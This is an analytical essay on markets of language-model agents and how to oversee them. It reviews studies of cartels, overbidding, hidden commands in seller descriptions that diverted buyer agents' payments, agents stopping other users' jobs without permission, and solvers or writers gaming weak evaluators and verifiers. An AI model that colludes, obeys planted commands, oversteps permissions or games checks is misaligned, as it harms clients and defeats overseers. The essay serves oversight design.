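The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Most of them failed, and the survivor then charged more than three times the unit cost. The Claude firms settled on a modest profit without any help. Each figure comes from only three runs, with 15 firms in total, but the differences between the models are large.

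In a market for the right to act, bidding more than a turn is worth is the equivalent of selling below cost. The experiment therefore suggests that some language models would repeat the old fault of overbidding, and that the resulting bankruptcies could lead to another old fault, a single buyer that pays almost nothing.

Karten and colleagues also told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. This helped when customers saw few prices. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five had the instruction. This was the harshest condition, and an auction resembles it most because the program compares every eligible bid.

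Other experiments found too little competition. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews studies in which independent pricing algorithms, including language models, kept prices above the competitive level. One explanation is that learning algorithms explore too little to discover that a lower price would be more profitable, since forcing them to explore brought prices down. Karten and colleagues also cite the benchmark Vending-Bench Arena, in which leading models formed price cartels. It is hard to predict from these results whether language-model bidders would compete too fiercely or too little, and the answer probably depends on both the model and the market.

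### The accounts of a cartel

Sellers collude by keeping prices high, and bidders collude by keeping bids low or by trading among themselves. Bankruptcy is less effective against a group than against a single agent, because payments between members cost the group nothing. Qi and colleagues therefore track the group's total wealth:

change in the group's wealth = rewards its members collect + payments from outsiders − payments to outsiders and the house

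Suppose a drafter and an editor form a cartel. The drafter buys notes from an outside researcher for 5. The editor buys the draft for 20, finishes the answer and collects a reward of 10.

| | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Editor | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Both together | 5 to the researcher | 10 from the evaluator | 5 |

The price of 20 doesn't change the total, and neither would any other price the editor paid the drafter. The editor will go bankrupt unless the drafter gives some of the money back. If the drafter returns 12 per task, it keeps 3 and the editor makes 2, so both can continue indefinitely. Anyone who looked at the price would think the draft was worth twice the reward.

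If the notes cost 12 instead of 5, the pair loses 2 per task, and no price between the two members can keep both solvent. But the editor might survive the drafter's bankruptcy by buying drafts from an outsider for 8 and making 2 each time. The lemma of Qi and colleagues therefore requires every part of the cartel that might survive to lose money in its dealings with outsiders, because otherwise bankruptcy would not remove all the members. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that other cartels may persist or even become monopolies.

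This is weak protection, because agents form cartels to make money. Suppose two drafters can each turn the notes into a draft that sells for 8. If they compete, the price of the notes rises towards 8. If one stays out and the other bids 1, the pair makes 7 per task, so the lemma doesn't apply. The researcher receives only 1 and goes bankrupt if the notes cost 2 to produce. The drafters' agreement creates a single-buyer state in a market with two capable buyers, and could break a chain that competition would have kept intact.

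The rules of Economy of Minds make such an agreement difficult. A newcomer has to outbid its highest rival, so even a copy of one of the drafters would push the price up. In the sequential auctions, mirror descent raises an agent's bid after a loss, which should make it hard for an agent to keep letting a rival win. Agents also don't choose their bids and can't pay one another outside the auction. A language model that set its own bids would have neither restriction. It could propose the arrangement in a message, or recognise that a bidding war would leave both drafters with almost nothing.

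### What strong competition guarantees

Trivedi and colleagues give the most optimistic result about strategic bidding. They prove that a single auction achieves at least 63% of the best possible value, and that this guarantee rises when strong rivals are reliably present. If at least two agents value the prompt at 90% or more of the expected top value on 90% of prompts, the guarantee is still only about 63%. It rises to about 74% with four such agents and about 84% with 16.

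Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Trivedi and colleagues simulated an auction among 110 models, using their recorded answers to more than 30,000 prompts. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, compared with 89.4% for sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average on that type. The auction lost up to 5.1% of the value when one strong model competed against three weak ones. Replacing one of the weak models with a second strong one reduced that loss to 0.8%.

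An algorithm, not a language model, chose the bids in this simulation. It searched for bids at which no bidder would gain much by changing only its own bid. The theory also assumes that bidders know what a prompt is worth to them on average and never bid more than that. The Gemini firms in Agent Bazaar did the equivalent of overbidding when they sold below cost. A cartel violates the assumption that bidders act alone.

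The result is also less reassuring for a chain than for a single prompt, because it measures only whether the right agent wins. If every bidder bids 30% less than the job is worth to it, the best agent still wins and the auction loses no value, but in a chain the seller would be underpaid. The two colluding drafters could be the best agents for the job, in which case the auction would score 100% even though the researcher went bankrupt.

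Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the platform could enter its own model, announce what each prompt is worth to that model, and bid exactly that amount. This would also limit a cartel. If the platform's drafter valued the notes at 6, the other two would have to pay the researcher at least 6 to win them.

### Text that persuades the buyer

In a classifier system, a message either matched a rule's condition or it didn't, so a rule could not argue for a higher bid. In markets of language-model agents, the seller writes the text for sale and a language model reads it before the next agent acts, so the seller can try to persuade or deceive that model.

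*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sellers could manipulate buyers in a simulated market where some agents bought on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses put false awards, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Newer models may resist better. The agents also did not learn from experience, so the study doesn't show whether repeated trading would make buyers more cautious or sellers more skilful.

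The 2026 markets could have the same weakness. The wake-up decisions in Economy of Minds and the assessor's scores in the sequential auctions both depend on a language model's reading of the current text. If a solver wrote that its answer had already passed every check, the verifier might stay asleep or get a low score, and the solver would avoid scrutiny without outbidding anyone. This follows from how the systems work, but neither team tested it.

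Language-model agents could also anticipate what the evaluator will probably check and produce work that looks right on those points. A classifier rule could exploit a flaw in the reward only after finding it by chance. If the agents succeed, the bucket brigade passes the reward back to those that helped. Parasitic behaviour could then appear much sooner than in the old systems, although none of these experiments measured this.

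An auction protects language models from some of their weaknesses. The shopping agents in Magentic Marketplace chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, so a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much as a slow one. They also chose worse with more options. Going from three search results to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A program that collects all the bids before picking the highest avoids both problems.

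### Owners outside the market

A classifier rule that lost its strength was deleted. If a language-model agent has an outside owner, its bankruptcy may cost the owner very little. The owner can pay for the agent's losses, run several agents at once, or replace a bankrupt agent with another under a new name.

Karten and colleagues tested the last two possibilities in a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest owner controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. When a seller's approval rating fell below 30%, the owner replaced it with a new seller that started at 80%. When the owner controlled three sellers, it took less than 5% of the revenue. When it controlled nine, it took between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. The buyers were therefore fairly good at avoiding fraud, but they also bought less, and the number of bids fell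 from about ten per round to six. Because the researchers built the dishonesty into the sellers, the experiment measures how well buyers resist fraud, not how often language models attempt it.

Replacing agents would be more profitable in a market that gives new agents starting wealth. If every new agent received 10, an owner could enter an agent, have it pay its 10 to another of the owner's agents and go bankrupt, then do the same with a new one. Economy of Minds avoids this because its own program creates all the agents. In a market open to outsiders, new agents would have to bring their own money, as Baum's rules implied.

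Giving agents separate owners can cause harm even when nobody is dishonest. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent with groups in which one coordinating agent served everyone. In one task, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could send messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

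Many of the separate agents did nothing. In groups of four, 66% of the Sonnet agents acted, but in groups of 16 only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

These agents had no prices, so the experiment doesn't show that a market would fail. A market might help, because the agents struggled largely because none of them took responsibility for ranking the jobs by value. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank them, groups of four and eight users did better than the coordinator. An auction for the computing budget could produce a similar ranking if the agents bid sensibly.

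Baum's ownership rules would prevent agents from stopping one another's jobs. But runs in which agents did this usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because some of the cancelled jobs were less valuable than those that replaced them. The rules could therefore lower the total result unless agents can also buy computing time from one another.

### Many agents on one model

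Random variation made classifier rules differ from one another, but agents that run on the same language model may make the same choice for the same reason. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server could process six jobs per round and the smaller one two. When GPT-6 Luna agents could see the previous round's traffic, all 16 chose the larger server first. The ten whose jobs it could not process then all switched to the smaller server, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups.

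In another test, nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents remained with one round to go. They learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. In all 24 trials where they were also told how it could recover, every agent chose it. In each of those trials, six jobs succeeded, three failed, and the smaller server went unused. Any one of the nine could have raised its chance of success from two in three to certainty by switching to the smaller server.

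An auction prevents this kind of crowding because only one agent wins each turn, but it does not prevent agents from making the same error in judging what a turn is worth. Suppose a turn is worth 6. If agents make different errors, some might bid 4, some 6 and some 9. Those that bid 9 go bankrupt, and the more accurate bidders remain. If all the agents run on one model that overestimates the turn, they all bid 9. Each agent loses 3 every time it wins until it goes bankrupt, and its replacement makes the same error. Hadfield and Koh similarly argue that prices in ordinary markets may stop reflecting what people want if the agents that buy for them make correlated errors.

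Economy of Minds avoids the pricing problem by using fixed bids, but its agents can still share errors in the work itself. A verifier may accept a solver's mistake because it would have made the same one, and the next agent then pays full price for a wrong answer.

Giving agents different information can help them avoid all making the same choice. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without explaining what to do with it. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread across the servers and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number. The different prompts in Economy of Minds may have a similar effect, but Qi and colleagues did not measure how often their agents made the same mistakes.

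## What do these failures mean for overseeing an agent market?

A market gives an overseer an unusually exact record of what happened. In Economy of Minds and the sequential auctions, one agent acts at a time, so an overseer can trace every change in the work to a single agent. The accounts show which agents bid, which one won, what it paid and who received the money. This record is clearer than the one from classifier systems that split a reward among all the active rules.

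The payment record doesn't show whether an agent behaved well. Parasitic rules and strong overgeneral rules both got rich through payments made exactly as the system specified. An overseer who took wealth as a sign of good conduct would have trusted them.

### Prices inherit the evaluator's mistakes

In a settled market, every price derives from the terminal reward, so an evaluator that rewards the wrong thing distorts every price in the chain.

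Suppose an evaluator pays 10 for a financial report that contains every figure the client asked for, but never checks the figures against the company's filings. In one task out of five, one of the figures doesn't exist. A careful writer leaves it out and earns nothing on that task, so it averages 8 per task and can't keep bidding more than that for the research notes. A writer that invents the missing figure earns 10 every time and can bid up to 10. If several writers invent figures, the price of the notes rises from 8 towards 10. The agents that gathered the notes get richer, though they did nothing wrong, and all the surviving accounts look healthy.

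The prompts that Gemp and colleagues wrote for News Market contain a milder version of this difference. One writing agent must reply that information is missing whenever the facts are insufficient. Another gives its best answer when the evidence is weak and marks it as low confidence. If the evaluator pays only for correct answers, a guess that is sometimes right earns more than a reply that information is missing. This is an inference from the payment rule, since the results don't separate the two prompts.

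A total can also hide poor results in its parts. In Cloudcast, the reward depended on the combined cost of five data-transfer scenarios, and Qi and colleagues found that some scenarios could get worse while the total barely changed. In response, the program rewrote an evaluating agent's prompt to predict the change in each scenario separately, but the reward still depended on the total.

Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case from economic theory, a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish normal machines from "mutants" that multiply faster, the mutants take over in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero. The agent markets of 2026 are far from this because their programs limit the population and control all copying. But Economy of Minds copies its richest agents, so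 it relies on wealth to distinguish useful agents from ones that merely multiply.

### Verifiers that stayed asleep

The scientific research run in Economy of Minds shows how hard it can be to interpret even a complete record. Qi and colleagues trained the population on 40 tasks, counted eleven successes and listed the path of ten. Verifiers acted in three of them:

| Task | Steps | Verifier turns | Score |
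|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 10 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 3 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 21 | 5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 4 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 33 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 10 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 39 | 3 | 0 | 0.80 |

On task 11, a physics problem about a superconducting device, a verifier checked the work after each of the three turns by an executor, the type of agent that carries out derivations. On task 33, about purifying a protein, the verifiers did not activate, so a planner, an executor and an answering agent finished with no separate check.

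Qi and colleagues explain that the executor had taken over the checks. By its fifth generation, its prompt included instructions to count equations against unknowns, test limiting cases and substitute its result back into the original equations, so another verifier turn would have added little. They describe their evidence as mechanistic and don't claim that any particular line in the prompt caused any particular answer.

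Another, more worrying reading is that the system lost an independent check. If an executor misreads the question and sets up the wrong equations, its answer will still look correct when substituted back into them. The decision to wake a verifier also depends on a language model's reading of the executor's work, so tidier work may get less scrutiny even if it is wrong. And because the verifiers never bid on task 33, there was no price to show what their check would have been worth.

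The list can't settle the matter. Task 8 was solved in three steps without a verifier before the executor's first major rewrite, so the run doesn't show a simple decline from much checking to none. The three successes with verifiers averaged 0.88 and the seven without averaged 0.81, but the tasks differed. The 29 failures, which the list leaves out, matter more. If verifiers were usually inactive in those, the rival reading would look much stronger.

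A separate verifier helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the executor. Suppose the executor's own checks leave errors in 10% of answers. A verifier that catches half of these errors cuts the rate to 5%. One that shares most of the executor's blind spots and catches only a tenth cuts it to 9%.

An experiment could decide between the two readings by freezing the late population and running the same questions with and without a compulsory verifier turn before the answer, then repeating the comparison with the executor's original prompt. If the extra turn helps the original executor but not the late one, Qi and colleagues are right. If it helps the late executor too, the system lost a useful check. Running the verifier on a different language model would show how much the shared model matters.

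Detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 5% would take several hundred tasks, but the scientific test set had only 20 questions. Planting a known mistake in the executor's work, such as a reversed sign, would mean the experiment needed far fewer tasks, because every task would then test whether the check catches a mistake.

### Rules from outside the market

Some of the early checking may have come from the designers' rules. These rules banned consecutive turns by the same role, so another role had to take over after each executor turn.

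Both teams kept other important decisions out of the auction. Qi and colleagues restricted who could finish a task, Gemp and colleagues used the assessor and a fixed order of work in mathematics, and both limited the number of steps. Neither team removed these rules one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the orderly behaviour came from the market. For an overseer, though, these rules are the most dependable part of the design, because no agent can override them by bidding more.

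A compulsory check could be one of these rules, and it should probably come late. Hadfield and Koh describe a result by Zhong (2025) for chains of agents that can each correct an error or introduce a new one. The best order ranks agents by their chance of correcting an error divided by their chance of introducing one, with the highest ratios last.

Suppose a verifier corrects half of all errors and spoils 2% of correct answers, while a reviser corrects 30% and spoils 10%. If 20% of drafts start out wrong, 12.6% end up wrong when the verifier goes last, and 17.0% when the reviser does. An auction will produce the better order only if the bids happen to favour it.

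### Paying for a check

In a bucket brigade, a verifier buys a draft, checks it and sells it to the next agent. The check is therefore worth only as much as it adds to the expected reward:

value of check = reward × share of drafts repaired × chance that the evaluator would have caught the error

Suppose the reward is 10 and a verifier raises the share of correct drafts from 80% to 90%. The verifier adds 1 to the expected reward if the evaluator catches every error, 0.5 if the evaluator catches half of them, and nothing if it catches none. The market will therefore buy the least checking where the evaluator is weakest, which is where the client needs checking most.

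Fixed bids can also penalise a verifier for finding a mistake. In the earlier example, the solver bids 5 and the answering agent bids 8. Add a verifier that bids 7:

| | Profit if the verifier approves | Profit if it finds a mistake, then approves the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 | 3 |
| Solver | 2 | 4 |
| Verifier | 1 | −1 |
| Answering agent | 2 | 2 |

If the verifier approves the draft, the answering agent pays it 8. If the verifier reports a mistake, the solver acts next instead and pays it only 5. The verifier then pays 7 for the repaired draft and sells it for 8, so it loses 1 overall. By making a mistake, the solver gets paid twice and doubles its profit. A market with these bids would gradually remove honest verifiers and keep those that approve everything. This prediction follows from the payment rules of Economy of Minds, but nobody has tested it. Trained bidders could reduce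 the problem by bidding less for drafts likely to contain mistakes.

The operator could pay for checks instead. In News Market, the assessor accounted for nearly half of the cost per task, and nobody charged the agents for it. Paying a verifier a flat fee per turn would be risky, because the agents in Baum and Durdanovic's economy quickly learned to collect any money that entered from outside. It might be safer to pay the verifier according to how many planted errors it catches, with a deduction for false alarms. The payment would then not depend on the verdict about the real draft or on how strict the evaluator is.

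Another option is to make careful agents more profitable. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists premiums for safety certification and a tax on adverse selection among its market-design measures. Adverse selection occurs when buyers can't distinguish careful sellers from careless ones, so the careful ones leave because they can't recover their higher costs. A certificate could help buyers tell them apart, but only if the certifier tests something the evaluator misses.

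### When safety is nobody's job

Even without prices, dividing work among agents can weaken checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because treating enough patients to catch 95% of cases cost about $1,445 per patient.

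Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of cases caught by a team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. Tests of a model on its own, or of a team on one task, therefore poorly predicted how a team would behave elsewhere.

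Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice harm and to try to fix harm they had noticed. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

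They also tried several remedies in the sepsis task. One was to name a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Another was a document setting out the safety requirements.

| Change to the team | Gain in safety score |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
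| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Combining the lead and the document was also the most reliable remedy in the recommender task, though it only partly closed the gap with Opus 4.6.

These teams were cooperative and had no market, so applying the result to a market is an inference. A market could well make the problem worse, because an agent that has sold its work loses nothing if the final answer is wrong. The safety lead also didn't have to outbid anyone before fixing a file. If it had to win an auction first, it would still be responsible for safety but couldn't count on having the authority to act.

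### The right to stop an action

In the olympiad mathematics market, checking stops as soon as the submitting agent wins an auction. This rule seems reasonable for a mathematics problem, where a premature answer forfeits little more than the reward, but it is a bad rule when a mistake could harm someone who isn't bidding.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a client's old files, a job that earns a reward of 10. There is a 1% chance that the client still needs them and would lose 5,000, so the expected harm is 50. The deleting agent bids 8. A guard agent must bid more than 8 to stop the deletion, and it loses that money whenever it succeeds, because the task then ends with no reward and no next buyer to pay it back.

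In this example, stopping makes sense whenever the chance of harm is above 0.2%, so the client could accept up to 499 unnecessary stops for each useful one. Agents may still overuse a free right to stop, and Gemp and colleagues warn their revising agents that reviewers sometimes flag correct solutions. That is a case for charging something, but it would be better to let the guard pause the action for free, have someone review the decision, and penalise a guard whose record is worse than the stakes justify.

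Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), cite the philosophers Debra Satz and Michael Walzer for the view that markets suit some goods and not others. They make the point about human needs, but the right to stop a harmful action also seems unsuited to a market, because those who would suffer the harm may have no agent in the auction.

### Warning signs for the old faults

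An operator could define a measurement for each of the old faults. Most of these measurements are proposals, and the last column gives the closest evidence.

| Fault | What to measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic agents | The result on the same tasks with an agent removed | Xu and colleagues replay turns with the runner-up during training, which is similar |
| Bids that lose touch with value | Each bid against what the turn actually brought in, starting with the last agent | Baum and Durdanovic compared last bids with rewards in Rush Hour |
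| Chains that starve | The share of states with only one capable buyer | Gemp and colleagues showed that such states can collapse a market, but didn't test the share as a warning |
| Chains that end too early | Path length, together with success on an independent test | Both fell in News Market when agents learned to bid too little |
| General agents that displace exceptions | How often rarely needed agents respond to staged cases | None |

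Removing an agent to see what changes is easy in Economy of Minds, because the population is already frozen for testing. But if two agents do the same job, removing only one may change nothing, so the operator should also remove groups of similar agents together. An agent that guards against a rare case will look useless on ordinary tasks, so the test needs to include staged rare cases.

Overseers should also replace wealth totals with separate accounts for different kinds of state. The overgeneral agent in the earlier example made an average profit of 100 a turn, which hid a loss of 400 on every turn in state B. The record contains the payments needed to see this loss, but someone has to decide which states to group together, and grouping A with B would hide it again.

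The number of bidders can also mislead, since a second bidder that can't do the job puts no pressure on the price. A large gap between the two highest bids is a better warning.

Path length alone is ambiguous. In Cloudcast, the listed paths ranged from 4 to 22 steps with no steady trend, because some tasks began one edit away from an improvement and others needed repairs. All ten paths included an agent that ran the official cost evaluation, but two lacked the agent that checked whether the program would build. Checks may tend to survive when they measure what the evaluator rewards, though a build check isn't needed after every edit.

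The operator can test rarely needed agents by staging the rare case and checking whether the right agent responds. If it responds correctly 59 times in a row, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one such case in 20. The staged cases should not affect any agent's pay, and they should differ from the planted errors that determine verifiers' fees. Otherwise the market will select agents that are good at passing the tests.

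### Oversight at the speed of trade

People can't follow thousands of trades as they happen, so Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Automated overseers would watch the market and flag signs of fraud or instability. Automated adjudicators could then freeze an account or transaction while they gathered evidence, and human experts would handle only the most complex, novel or serious cases. All three would rely on tamper-proof records. The proposals are untested, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying them first in supervised pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy use.

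This arrangement should work best against sudden or conspicuous problems, such as a bubble or a pair of agents that keep paying each other without earning a reward. It seems less suited to faults that look normal. A strong overgeneral agent can earn a steady income for as long as it survives, and verifiers can become less active over many tasks. An overseer that learns what is normal from the market's history may learn to accept both.

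Freezing an agent can also cause damage. If only two agents can translate English into Korean and the overseer freezes one, the other becomes the only buyer and can stop paying its suppliers. An operator may need to have a substitute ready or set a temporary minimum price.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that contribute more to earn higher prices and better reputations, but they also warn that agents may obtain rewards without doing the intended work. The history of classifier systems supports the warning more than the expectation. A tamper-proof record can prove that an agent was paid, but not that it deserved the payment.

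Records could also fail in open markets because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, agents might erase or falsify their histories. They cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived participants can manipulate their records. Even accurate records can do harm if buyers all choose the few agents with long, favourable histories, leaving newcomers little chance to compete.

Someone also has to be liable when the market causes harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, much as the law treats a company. This approach suits a bucket brigade, where several agents may have contributed to a bad result and the last one to act may be the least to blame. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering each agent to a person or firm that answers for its actions, but note that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or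 control. They also consider letting agents own assets that a court could seize. In the earlier example, though, the client could lose 5,000 to an agent with a balance of 30, so seizing the agent's assets would recover little of the loss.
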